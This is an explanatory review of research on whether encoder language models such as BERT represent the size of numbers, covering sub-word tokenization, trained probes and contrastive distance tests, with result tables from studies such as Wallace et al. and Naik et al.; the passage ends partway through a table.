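# Do encoder language models represent the size of numbers? Evidence from probes and contrastive tests

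## What would it mean for an encoder to represent a number's size?

An encoder language model is a neural network that reads a whole text and returns a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each piece of that text. Search engines, classifiers and programs that extract facts from documents then use the vectors instead of the words. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018); RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLM are later relatives. Training tends to give words with similar uses similar vectors, but it is less obvious what similarity should mean for numbers. "710" shares most of its characters with "71" but is ten times as large, and the consecutive numbers "799" and "800" have no digits in common.

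Two research groups asked in 2019 whether such vectors carry the size of a number. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, had noticed that NAQANet, a question-answering system, was surprisingly good at comparisons. On DROP, a reading test with questions that call for counting, sorting and adding, it scored 49 out of 100 overall but 89 on questions about which of two things was larger. The system had no component for magnitude, and its training examples never gave the value of a number, so they examined the vectors. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, started from the meaning of text, arguing that a headline that warns of 1.5 C of warming should not get a vector that would serve equally well for 100 C. There was also a reason to doubt encoders in particular. According to *Representing Numbers in NLP*, a survey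 by Thawani, Pujara and colleagues (2021), BERT did five times worse on DROP when the answer was a number than when it was a stretch of text.

### Training on hidden words

Naik and colleagues tested only static word vectors, an older technology in which each word has one fixed vector. In word2vec or GloVe, for example, "71" has the same vector in a street address as in a basketball score. An encoder computes new vectors for every text, and the vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) can draw on the tokens on both sides. A decoder, such as a GPT model, has almost the same parts, but each token can draw only on the tokens to its left, which suits decoders to generating text.

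Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to fill in hidden words, using about 3.3 billion words of text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. In each passage they picked 15% of the tokens at random. They replaced 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. At every picked position the model assigned a probability to each entry in a vocabulary of 30,000, and training adjusted the weights to make the original token more probable. At the same time, they trained the model to decide whether one sentence had followed another.

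This objective does not reward near misses. If the hidden token was "60", probability assigned to "61" is penalized exactly as much as probability assigned to "banana". Whatever BERT's vectors encode about size must therefore come from the contexts in which numbers appear. Those contexts do carry some information about size. Naik and colleagues point out that days of the month stop at 31 and percentages usually stop at 100, so small and large numbers appear near different words.

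The standard version, BERT-base, has 12 layers, and each layer returns a vector of 768 numbers for each token. So "71" has twelve vectors in any one sentence and a different twelve in another. An experimenter has to say which layer and context a vector comes from.

### How a number comes apart

BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 entries cannot hold every number. Its tokenizer, WordPiece, keeps frequent words whole and breaks the rest into sub-word pieces, working from left to right and taking the longest matching entry at each step (*Between words and characters*, 2021). *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan, 2023) gives the example of $799. The vocabulary has no entry for "799", so WordPiece splits it into "79", the longest match, and "##9", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. These pieces have nothing in common with those of 800 and, worse, the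 first is also the token for the number 79.

Such splitting makes it harder for an encoder to represent a number's size. It also affects numbers unevenly, because whether a number stays whole depends on its frequency in text, not its size. Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan conclude that the splitting "by construction" prevents an accurate model of how 799 relates to 800. That seems too strong, because the twelve layers between the pieces and the final vectors could in principle combine "79" and "##9" into something that reflects 799.

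There is good evidence that splitting numbers into pieces hurts performance in practice. In *FiNER*, Loukas, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2022) trained models to label amounts in company filings with accounting tags. BERT, which split "9,323.0" into five pieces and "12.78" into three, scored 75.1 out of 100. An older kind of network scored 77.3 when it kept every word whole, but only 71.3 when it was given sub-word pieces from BERT's vocabulary. Loukas and colleagues attribute the loss to the need to label several fragments consistently, and the right tag depends mostly on the surrounding words and little on the exact value. Their result therefore measures how much splitting hurts labelling, not how well BERT represents size.

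Splitting a number also leaves the experimenter with two or more vectors for it. The experimenter can average them, or use the vector of a special token that BERT places before every input. But Devlin and colleagues warn that this token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, which further trains all the model's weights on labelled examples of a task.

Current decoder models don't split numbers into irregular pieces as BERT does. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, early Llama versions and Qwen split every number into single digits, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. These newer models represent 799 and 800 as one token each, so findings about BERT's trouble with such a pair may not carry over.

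### Magnitude and numeration

Naik and colleagues separate two things that a good number vector should capture. Magnitude is the size of the quantity, which fixes order and distance: 3 is less than 4, and far nearer to 4 than to a million. Numeration is the link between different symbols for one number, such as "3" and "three". (The 2021 survey uses "numeration" for something else, the recovery of the value 19.0 from the string "19", for which "decoding" is the clearer name.)

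A model can order numbers by size without placing each digit near its word, and vice versa. It might order the digits from 1 to 9 in one region of the space and the words from "one" to "nine" in another, far from the digits. It might instead place each digit near its word but scatter the pairs at random.

Both properties differ from skill at arithmetic. *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 49 language models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Some sentence pairs tested comparison (does "20 m" imply "less than 80 m"?), and others tested notation ("16 shirts" and "sixteen shirts"). Models specialised in mathematics beat their general-purpose counterparts at arithmetic but not at comparison or notation, and on those two tasks small fine-tuned models could match large ones.

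### Three claims in one word

In machine learning "representation" is often just another name for a vector inside a model. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, contrasts this thin use with the one that philosophers of cognitive science favour, where the statement that a system represents a property helps to explain what the system does. Applied to the size of numbers, the word can cover three different claims:

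- The value can be decoded: some procedure recovers 71, or something close to it, from the vector for "71".
- The vectors are arranged by value: 71 lies nearer to 72 than to 710.
- The model uses the value: when it fills a gap or answers a question, the output depends on the size information in the vector.

A number's value can be decodable from its vector even if the vectors are not arranged by size. The value may be encoded in a few of the 768 coordinates, while the others, which may reflect spelling or typical context, determine which vectors are close. Neither decoding nor arrangement shows that the model uses the size information. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, notes that for linguistic properties in general, a correlation between a model's vectors and a property leaves open whether that property plays any part in the model's predictions. To show use,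 one has to remove the size information from the vector, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse.

Harding therefore lists information and use as separate conditions on representation, and adds a third, that misrepresentation must be possible. For example, the vector for "799" could lead the model to treat the number as 79. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third condition. The disagreement matters less for experiments on numbers than the distinction between information and use, which both sides recognise.

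Which claim matters in practice depends on the application. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) considers the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two candidate answers, one naming a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A typical search system turns all three texts into vectors and returns the answer whose vector is closest to the question's. It never decodes the percentages, so the result depends entirely on the distances between the vectors. The same is true of a search through clinical notes, where "120/80" and "180/110" may be the only difference between a healthy patient and one in danger. An accounting tagger, by contrast, adds a trained layer on top of the encoder, and that layer can extract a value that distance alone would miss.

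### A trained probe and a distance comparison

The first two claims need different tests. Experimenters test whether a value can be decoded by training a probe, a small model that predicts the value from the encoder's vectors. The encoder stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. To test whether the vectors are arranged by value, experimenters can use a contrastive test, which requires no training. It checks whether one item's vector lies closer to a second item's vector than to a third's, for example whether the vector for 3 lies closer to the vector for 4 than to the vector for 5.

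A linear probe can decode numbers' values from vectors that are not arranged by value, as a toy model with two coordinates shows. The second coordinate equals the number's value, and the first is 5 for odd numbers and −5 for even ones, so 3 is at (5, 3), 4 at (−5, 4) and 5 at (5, 5). A linear probe can only multiply each coordinate by a weight and add up the results with a constant. Trained on 1, 2, 4 and 5, it learns a weight of 0 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, and it returns exactly 3 for the unseen number 3. But the distance from 3 to 4 is about 10, while the distance from 3 to 5 is 2, so the contrastive test fails, as it would for any three consecutive numbers.

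Conversely, if an encoder's representations of numbers lie along a horseshoe-shaped curve, neighbouring numbers are still close together, but a linear probe predicts the wrong sizes for part of the range.

A probe is trained, so some of its success may come from what the probe learned rather than from what the encoder represents. *DirectProbe* (2021) argues that the choice of classifier, and even how its training is initialized, affects the result, and recommends studying the geometry directly instead. Belinkov treats distance methods as probes without parameters, which partly avoid the problem of what the probe has learned. But a distance depends on every coordinate, including those unrelated to size, whereas trained probes can pick up highly non-linear patterns, as Wallace and colleagues note of their own. A failed distance test is therefore weak evidence that the value is missing.

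### The scores

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the toy model, the similarity is 0.97 between 3 and 5 but −0.35 between 3 and 4. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors (1, 1) and (100, 100) have a similarity of 1, and a model that stored size only in the length of its vectors would fail any cosine test. Naik and colleagues repeated their comparisons with straight-line distance and got similar results.

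Researchers commonly score a probe's predictions in three ways. Suppose the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 26.

- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, here √((4 + 0 + 16)/3), or about 2.6, in the same units as the numbers themselves.
- R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for: 1 minus the sum of squared errors (20) over the sum of squared distances from the mean (200), which gives 0.90.
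- Spearman correlation compares rank order alone, on a scale from −1 to 1; it is 1 here, and would drop to 0.5 if the probe had predicted 12, 26 and 20.

An RMSE is hard to interpret without knowing the range of the numbers being predicted. A probe that answers 49.5 for every whole number from 0 to 99 has an RMSE of about 29 and an R² of 0, while one that answers 4,999.5 for every whole number from 0 to 9,999 has an RMSE of about 2,887. Spearman correlation measures only whether the answers are in the right order, so a probe that answered 1, 2 and 3,000 for 10, 20 and 30 would still score 1.

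## Can a trained probe read a number's value from a frozen encoder?

A trained probe can read a number's approximate value from BERT's frozen vectors, but it often fails to pick the largest of several close values when the numbers are in the thousands. The main evidence comes from Wallace and colleagues, who probed BERT and several other sources of number vectors. Their scores should be read with caution because a small network with random weights beat BERT in all nine main comparisons.

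### The system behind the experiment

NAQANet, the question-answering system that prompted the experiment, represents each word by joining its GloVe vector to the output of a small network that processes the word's characters. The system can answer by copying words from the passage or the question, giving a count from 0 to 9, or adding and subtracting numbers in the passage.

NAQANet can answer sum and difference questions without information about the size of the numbers. Suppose a question asks how many years passed between Super Bowl XXXI and Super Bowl XXXVII, and the passage gives their years as 1997 and 2003. NAQANet only has to assign a minus sign to one year and a plus sign to the other, and it can choose the signs from the surrounding words. Ordinary arithmetic then gives the answer.

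Questions about the longest, shortest or largest thing depend on size. To find the longest field goal in a football report, a system has to pick out the field goals and compare their lengths. NAQANet scored 69 out of 100 on questions of this kind with numerical answers. It scored 89 on either-or comparisons, but random guessing would get about half of these right.

When Wallace and colleagues then added a random number between 1 and 20 to every number in a passage, NAQANet's score on questions about the longest or shortest thing fell by 3.6 points, from 67.7. When they instead multiplied the numbers by a number from 11 to 100, it fell by 35.7 points. So NAQANet could compare numbers of familiar size but did far worse with larger ones.

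### Three tasks and their probes

To test the vectors themselves, Wallace and colleagues gave each model isolated numbers, not sentences. They froze the pre-trained models and trained probes for three tasks:

- Largest of five: the probe receives the vectors of five numbers and has to say which number is the largest. It is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the vectors one after another, with a final layer that gives each of the five positions a probability. A guess is right 20% of the time.
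- Decoding: the probe receives one vector and has to return the number's value, for example 71.0 for "71". They used both a linear probe and a three-layer network, which can also pick up curved patterns.
- Addition: the probe receives the vectors of two numbers, joined end to end, and has to return their sum. It is another three-layer network, and its training examples give only the sum, never the two values.

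For each range, such as 0 to 99, they shuffled the whole numbers, trained the probe on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They did this for five shuffles and averaged the scores. For addition, both numbers in a test pair came from the 20%, so neither had been used in training.

Testing on unseen numbers is essential because BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, while the range from 0 to 99 provides only 80 training numbers. With so many weights, even a linear probe could fit all 80 values exactly if the vectors were random, but it would learn nothing that helped it predict the other 20.

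At first, they drew the five numbers in each list at random from the whole range, but these were usually far enough apart to be easy to distinguish. So they picked one number and generated its neighbours by adding random offsets from a bell curve, rounding each result to the nearest available number. They set the variance of the offsets to 0.01 times the size of the range, which makes a typical offset about 1 for numbers up to 99 and about 10 for numbers up to 9,999. Relative to the range, the offsets are ten times smaller for the larger range, so some decline in accuracy from the small range to the large one is built into the task.

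### Rough size and fine order

The main alternatives to BERT were GloVe and ELMo. ELMo is an older model whose vectors also depend on context, but it builds them from a word's characters instead of sub-word pieces. The three baselines were random vectors, a character network with random weights, and a one-element vector containing the number's logarithm. The table gives accuracy for the largest-of-five task and RMSE for decoding with the three-layer probe.

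| Source of the vectors | Largest of five, 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9,999 | Decoding error, 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 29.86 | 292.88 | 2,882.62 |
| GloVe | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 2.23 | 13.77 | 174.21 |
| ELMo | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.35 | 13.48 | 62.20 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 3.21 | 29.00 | 431.78 |
| Untrained character network | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 2.64 | 9.67 | 44.40 |
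| The number itself (log scale) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 11.23 | 275.50 |

BERT's decoding error grows more than a hundredfold from the first range to the last, but the range also grows a hundredfold. Always guessing the middle of the range would give errors of about 29, 289 and 2,887 across the three ranges, roughly the same as the random vectors. BERT's errors are 11%, 10% and 15% of those values, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. So the probe recovers rough size almost as well in the thousands as below 100.

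Probes are less reliable at ordering numbers that are close together. On the largest-of-five task, BERT's accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.62 and then to 0.52 as the range of numbers grows. This is compatible with the decoding error of 432, which is small enough to tell 2,000 from 7,000 but far larger than the gaps of about 10 in the longest-range lists. If anything, 0.52 is higher than the decoding error would suggest. The list probe may have used small local differences, such as a different final piece, that the decoding probe could not turn into an exact value.

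The linear probe did nearly as well as the three-layer one on small numbers. On the range from 0 to 50, its error was 3.23 for BERT, against 13.86 for random vectors. On 0 to 999, its error for BERT was 64.42, more than double that of the three-layer probe, while its error was 23.27 for GloVe and 21.53 for ELMo. An error of 64.42 still corresponds to an R² of about 0.95. A linear probe can therefore recover most of the information about size in BERT's vectors, and the three-layer probe recovers some of the rest.

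Addition gave similar results, with errors of 4.56, 67.81 and 454.78 for BERT. This is weak evidence that the encoder does more than represent each value, because a linear probe that can read each value from its own vector can also read the sum from the two vectors together by applying the same weights to both.

Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of number:

- On whole numbers from −50 to 50, BERT reached 0.94 on the largest-of-five task, close to ELMo's 0.96 and above GloVe's 0.89.
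- With one decimal place, BERT scored 0.82 up to 99.9 and 0.51 up to 999.9, against 0.91 and 0.59 for ELMo. In half of these lists all five numbers had the same whole part, as in 15.3, 15.6 and 15.1, so the order depended on the last digit alone.
- On number words from "zero" to "ninety-nine", BERT scored only 0.66, against 0.82 for ELMo and 0.90 for GloVe. Its decoding error was 13.55, about four times its error on the same numbers written in digits.

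Small differences between these scores mean little. BERT's 0.52, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the five shuffles. In the notes to their published code, Wallace and colleagues say that a simplified version of the code reproduces the trends but not the exact figures, and that individual runs vary a good deal. They also advise researchers to tune the probe slightly for each kind of vector, so that a poorly tuned probe doesn't lower the model's score.

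### What a network with random weights can do

The most important result in the table is the untrained character network's. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about numbers or language, yet it scores 0.84 on the largest range, where BERT scores 0.52. Its decoding error on that range is about a tenth of BERT's.

This is possible because a written number's digits and their places determine its value. For example, 4,271 is 4 × 1,000 + 2 × 100 + 7 × 10 + 1, so any vector that records which digit is in each place contains the value. Such a vector could have 40 coordinates, ten for each of four places, with a 1 for each digit present and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe trained on every digit in every place can decode all numbers up to 9,999 exactly, even though the vector records only the spelling. A character network with random weights produces a scrambled version of such a vector,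 which the probe learns to unscramble.

Random vectors are therefore too weak a baseline for models that read digits, because a probe can get information from the digits even when the network is untrained. Such a model's score is evidence that training taught it something about size only if it beats the untrained network's score.

GloVe is different because it treats each number as an indivisible symbol. The information in its vector for "71" must come from the texts in which "71" appeared, not from the digits 7 and 1. GloVe's 0.90 on small numbers is therefore good evidence that a model can learn size from context.

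BERT falls in between. Most numbers below 100 are frequent enough to have their own entries in its vocabulary, so its score of 0.95 on that range probably reflects learned information too. BERT splits most four-digit numbers into pieces, and the probe could use the identity of those pieces much as it uses digits. Wallace and colleagues did not test a BERT with random weights, which would be the natural comparison. Their closest substitute was an untrained LSTM that reads characters. It scored 0.55 on the largest range, about the same as BERT, and its decoding error was 210, half of BERT's.

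Probes on the vectors from NAQANet's trained character network reached 0.82 on the largest range, slightly less than probes on the untrained network. Adding the GloVe vectors lowered the score to 0.72. So NAQANet may have needed to learn very little about the sizes of numbers, because its character network may have passed on the digits and its later layers learned to compare them.

Even when the probe received the number itself, it scored only 0.68 on the largest range. Wallace and colleagues tried several smaller and differently built probes and still had trouble training them on large ranges. Part of the reason may be the logarithmic scale, on which 5,000 and 5,010 differ by less than 0.001, but they report that alternatives to it did worse. The gap between BERT's 0.52 and a perfect score therefore may not be due entirely to BERT. The probe can do much better with suitable vectors, though,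 since it reached 0.88 when trained together with a character network.

### Why BERT did worse than ELMo

Wallace and colleagues suspect that sub-word pieces are the cause, since two numbers close in value can split very differently. Padding in character networks illustrates the problem. These networks need inputs of a minimum length, so software adds filler to short words, usually on the right. With "x" as the filler, "11" becomes "11xxx" and "110" becomes "110xx", so the first 1 is worth 10 in one and 100 in the other. With the filler on the left, they become "xxx11" and "xx110", and each position always has the same place value. This change alone substantially reduced the networks' errors on unseen numbers.

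BERT's tokenizer also works from the left, splitting numbers into pieces, so it creates the same difficulty as padding on the right. The piece "79" is worth 790 at the start of "799" but 7,900 at the start of "7991". BERT's layers can recover the value only if they use the number of digits that follow.

The hypothesis is plausible and fits BERT's weak results on decimals, but these experiments can't confirm it because ELMo and BERT differ in architecture and training text as well as in how they split numbers. BERT also did worst of the pre-trained models on number words, which contain no digits to split, although it may split hyphenated words too.

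Later evidence is mixed. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) used linear probes to predict the typical mass, length and price of objects from sentences such as "The dog is heavy". ELMo picked the right order of magnitude slightly more often than BERT (36% against 33% for mass, 37% against 33% for price). Zhang and colleagues linked this to ELMo's use of characters, and tried scientific notation to improve BERT. But the test sentences contained no numbers, so any effect of splitting numbers into pieces would have to come from training, and the two models had again trained on different texts.

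Results from Deng and colleagues give reason to doubt that splitting is the whole explanation. They compared digits with number words in 13 newer models that turn whole texts into vectors, some encoders and some built on decoders. Number words tend to consist of ordinary vocabulary entries, so they should avoid most of the damage from splitting. Most of the models did better with words, but only slightly, and their accuracy remained low. The study tested distances rather than training a probe, so splitting could still be the cause of BERT's poor probe scores.

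### Numbers outside the training range

So far the probes have faced unseen numbers from inside the range of their training numbers, which is called interpolation. The results are much worse for extrapolation, where the test numbers lie outside it. Wallace and colleagues trained the largest-of-five probe on numbers from 0 to 150 and tested it on three ranges above that:

| Source of the vectors | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
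|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ELMo | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Random vectors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Untrained character network | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Character LSTM trained with the probe | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

With BERT's vectors, the probe was somewhat better than guessing just beyond the training range and no better than guessing further out. Decoding also failed for numbers above the training range. A probe trained on BERT's vectors for numbers from −500 to 500 usually predicted a value near the highest training value when given a larger number. With word2vec's vectors, the predictions got smaller as the numbers grew.

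These failures could come from the probe rather than the vectors. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to return the number they received, using numbers between −5 and 5, and tested them on numbers between −20 and 20. Every type of network with a non-linear component failed outside the training range, and the more strongly non-linear ones failed worse. A three-layer decoding probe could therefore fail above 500 even if BERT's vectors contained the exact value in the simplest possible form.

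That explanation fits the largest-of-five results less well. The probe was the same type of network in every row of the table, yet it scored 0.80 on 151–160 with the untrained character network and 0.35 with BERT. So it can extrapolate a little from some vectors. Numbers from 151 to 159 differ only in their last digit, and a probe that has learned to compare last digits on smaller numbers can do the same here if the vectors record digits by position. BERT's vectors apparently lack such a regular pattern, or the probe did not find it.

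In practice, the solution is to train on a wider range of numbers. Wallace and colleagues added copies of NAQANet's training examples with larger numbers, which doubled its score on questions about the largest or smallest thing in passages with large numbers.

Better encoders alone did not remove the problem. In *Have You Seen That Number?*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021) multiplied the quantities, counts and sums of money in the same reading test by 100. NAQANet fell from 49 to 26 points, a system built on RoBERTa fell from 84 to 59, and GenBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on numerical tasks, fell from 72 to 45. The newer systems scored far higher than NAQANet but lost about as many points. Most numbers in the training passages are small (the median count is 31, although the largest is over 48 million), so the systems had little practice with large ones. However, these encoders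 were not frozen, and the loss may arise in the layers that compute the answer rather than in the vectors.

### Later encoders and decoders

*Laying Anchors* (Sharma, Taware and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to repeating the 2019 tests on later encoders. It probed GenBERT and MWP-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training on mathematical word problems, on numbers up to 10 billion. At finding the largest number in a list, GenBERT scored 92% for numbers up to 100 and 83% for numbers above 10,000, while MWP-BERT scored 93% and 79%.

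These figures are not comparable with BERT's much lower 52%, because Sharma and colleagues drew the numbers in each list at random, a method that Wallace and colleagues had given up as too easy. They also used different probes and added up the vectors from BERT's last four layers. Numbers between 10,000 and 10 billion usually lie far apart in a random list, so an error in about one list in five is a poor result and suggests that extra numerical training did not fix the weakness with large numbers.

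Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) looked beyond encoders in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, applying linear models to the vectors of large language models from major providers. They recovered numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, though results were worse for more decimal places and for mixtures of positive and negative numbers. The linear probe on BERT achieved about the same R² for 0 to 999 in 2019, but BERT's vectors still did badly on close numbers in that range.

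*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a far higher figure, an R² above 0.998, for Mistral-7B, a decoder. Its linear probe predicted the logarithm of the value and worked on a mixture of ordinary and scientific notation. Even so, half of the probe's answers were off by more than 2.3%, or more than 115 for a number near 5,000. The R² dropped to 0.51 on numbers in scientific papers.

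The 2019 results may also depend on the form of the probe. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), probes that assume numbers are encoded in a wave-like pattern recovered whole numbers from the vectors of Llama 3 and other decoders with very high accuracy. The probes on BERT did not assume this pattern, so they may have missed precise information in its vectors.

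## Do numbers close in value lie close together in vector space?

A probe can recover a number's rough size from BERT's vectors, but this does not show whether the vectors are arranged by size. The standard test for that is the contrastive test of Naik and colleagues, who applied it only to static word vectors. Most later groups used it to evaluate number vectors they had designed themselves. The evidence on encoders comes from related tests.

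### Triples of three difficulties

Each test is a triple (x, x+, x−) in which x+ is the item closest to x in value and x− is further away. The vectors pass if x lies closer to x+ than to x−. Naik and colleagues made the test easier or harder by changing x−:

- Broad: x− is the number furthest from x, as in (3, 4, 1000000).
- Strict: x− is the second-closest number, as in (3, 4, 5).
- One-against-all: x+ must lie closer to x than every other number on the list does, as in (3, 4, all others).

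They left out triples such as (3, 2, 4), because 2 and 4 are equally far from 3. Random vectors pass about half of the broad and strict tests, but only about one in 2,260 of the one-against-all tests on a list of 2,260 numbers.

Suppose the vector for 3 is (4, 3), the vector for 4 is (3, 4), the vector for 5 is (5, 0) and the vector for 1,000,000 is (−3, 4). All four have length 5. The cosine similarity of 3 and 4 is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.80 for 3 and 5, and 0 for 3 and 1,000,000, so these vectors pass both the strict and the broad test. Now suppose 30 has the vector (1, 1), perhaps because 3 and 30 both often appear in dates. Its similarity to 3 is 0.99, which is higher than 0.96, so the vectors fail the one-against-all test.

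### Good coarse order, poor fine order

Naik and colleagues used 2,260 numbers found in all the ready-made sets of vectors and ran 2,260 tests at each difficulty level, using cosine similarity to measure closeness. The sets came from three training methods. SkipGram, the method behind word2vec, learns to predict the words near a given word. GloVe learns from counts of how often words occur together. FastText extends SkipGram by also learning vectors for strings of characters inside words.

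The table gives the percentage of tests passed. The last column gives the R² of a separate experiment, described below.

| Static vectors | One-against-all | Strict | Broad | Nearest-neighbour R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 49.8 | 49.3 | – |
| GloVe, 6 billion words, 50 coordinates | 7.7 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 0.53 |
| GloVe, 6 billion words, 300 coordinates | 18.4 | 62.9 | 84.0 | 0.62 |
| GloVe, 840 billion words, 300 coordinates | 11.1 | 55.4 | 88.5 | 0.83 |
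| FastText, Wikipedia | 13.9 | 60.0 | 96.2 | 0.71 |
| SkipGram, window of 5 words | 8.9 | 55.4 | 96.4 | 0.76 |
| SkipGram, grammatical context | 3.3 | 52.0 | 94.6 | 0.41 |

SkipGram with a window of five words passes 96% of the broad tests, 55% of the strict ones and 9% of the one-against-all tests. The 9% is still far above chance, since it amounts to 200 passes where guessing would give one. The strict score is only about five points above chance, so the vectors put the second-closest number ahead of the closest one almost half the time.

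More coordinates helped GloVe when the training text stayed the same, but far more text did not improve its fine order.

The broad scores probably make the vectors look better than they are. On a list that runs from 0 to 1,000,000, the furthest number from everything below 500,000 is 1,000,000. Nearly all the broad tests then have the same x−, so a set of vectors can pass most of them just because the vector for 1,000,000 is unusual. Consistent with this, a version of GloVe trained on 42 billion words passed 92% of the broad tests by cosine similarity but only 55% by straight-line distance, while its strict score hardly changed.

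Naik and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour experiment, which does not depend on a single number in this way. They treated the values of 80% of the 2,260 numbers as known and predicted each of the other 20% from the known numbers whose vectors were closest to its own. If the three closest vectors belonged to 68, 72 and 75, for example, the prediction would be their average, about 71.7. The method does not learn to favour some coordinates over others, so it can succeed only if numbers of similar size lie near each other.

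The R² ranged from 0.41 to 0.83 across the ready-made sets, which is good evidence of a coarse order. The sets rank differently on R² than on the broad tests. SkipGram with grammatical context passes more broad tests than the largest GloVe but has half its R².

### Why coarse order appears at all

Naik and colleagues checked whether the different contexts of small and large numbers could explain the coarse order. They sampled a million sentences with numbers in them from Wikipedia and Gigaword, a collection of news text, and looked at the word right after each number. They compared the numbers from 1 to 10 with numbers above 500, and then with numbers above higher thresholds, up to 100,000.

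Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which shows how much more often a word and a class of numbers occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

Suppose 40% of the numbers in a text are small, 1% are followed by "percent", and 0.8% are both. The ratio is 0.008 / (0.4 × 0.01) = 2, so "percent" follows small numbers twice as often as it would if size made no difference. The score is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is positive here and would be negative for a ratio below 1.

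The words and symbols most typical of small numbers were percent signs, month names and, in the news text, "p.m." and "billion". Numbers above 500 typically came before "Summer", "Census", "Film" and "Election". Above 3,000, the typical words included "BC", "inhabitants" and "block", as in "9600 block of Washington Boulevard", and above 10,000 they included "ZIP".

These contexts would be enough to separate 3 from 2,004, but many of them have little to do with quantity. "Summer", "Census" and "Election" follow numbers above 500 because those numbers are years, and a ZIP code is a label. Part of the coarse order may therefore reflect the difference between counts and years or codes, and match size only by coincidence. The poor strict scores are also unsurprising, because much the same words follow 2003 and 2004. Training new vectors only on sentences with numbers made no significant difference.

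People also find close numbers harder to compare, and take longer with 8 and 9 than with 2 and 9. Naik and colleagues mention this parallel but think the vectors do worse on close numbers for a different reason, namely these contexts.

### Matching digits to number words

The tests for numeration follow the same pattern, with triples such as (3, three, four) and (3, three, billion). Few number words have vectors, so each set had only 109 to 572 tests. No set passed more than 2% of the one-against-all tests, and strict scores ranged from 48% to 59%, close to chance.

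The broad scores vary much more. Five of the six GloVe sets passed between 79% and 89% of the tests, but the sixth passed only 10%, and SkipGram with a window of five words passed 14%. Those two scores are too far below 50% to be chance. For most digits, the number word furthest in value, usually a very large one, lies closer in vector space than the correct word does. This may be because words like "billion" often come right after digits and so share their surroundings, whereas "three" tends to replace "3" rather than appear beside it.

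The choice of distance measure also affects the results. FastText vectors trained on Wikipedia passed 42% of the broad numeration tests by cosine similarity and 99% by straight-line distance. Naik and colleagues report similar results for the two measures, which is true for most of the magnitude tests but not for the broad numeration tests.

Straight-line distance and cosine similarity can give different results on the same test. Suppose the digits lie in one row, with 3 at (3, 0), and the words lie in a parallel row, with "three" at (3, 10) and "four" at (4, 10). The straight-line distance from 3 is 10 to "three" and 10.05 to "four", so the strict test passes. The cosine similarity of 3 is 0.29 with "three" and 0.37 with "four", so the same test fails. At least one family of encoders has a similar layout. In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) found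 that the vectors ALBERT assigns to digits and number words before its first layer form two separate clusters, in which values increase in the same direction.

### Vectors designed to pass

Several groups have used the triples as a target. In *Learning Numeral Embedding*, Jiang, Nian and colleagues (2020) wanted vectors for any number, including those too rare for a model to learn separately. They chose a few hundred typical numbers from Wikipedia as prototypes and represented every other number as a weighted average of the prototypes' vectors, which they trained with SkipGram.

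In one version, a prototype's weight is the inverse of its distance from the number on a logarithmic scale. With only two prototypes, 10 and 1,000, the number 200 would get 35% of its vector from 10 and 65% from 1,000. Numbers like 799 and 800 get almost the same weights, so their vectors are almost the same. In the other version, each prototype is the centre of a bell curve, and its weight is the probability that the number came from that curve.

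Jiang and colleagues ran the triples test on 2,342 common numbers, using the raw distances between vectors. They then trained a small network to decode each number's value, following Wallace and colleagues. The table also gives the average rank, by vector distance, of the number closest in value. This rank is 1 if that number's vector is always the nearest, and would be about 1,170 for random vectors.

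| Vectors | One-against-all | Strict | Average rank | Decoding error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SkipGram | 12.2 | 51.0 | 144 | 14,879 |
| Network that reads the digits | 7.3 | 51.8 | 159 | 20,950 |
| Logarithm of the value, untrained | 83.9 | 78.2 | 1.2 | 5,551 |
| Prototypes, inverse distance | 67.7 | 71.9 | 15.9 | 2,724 |
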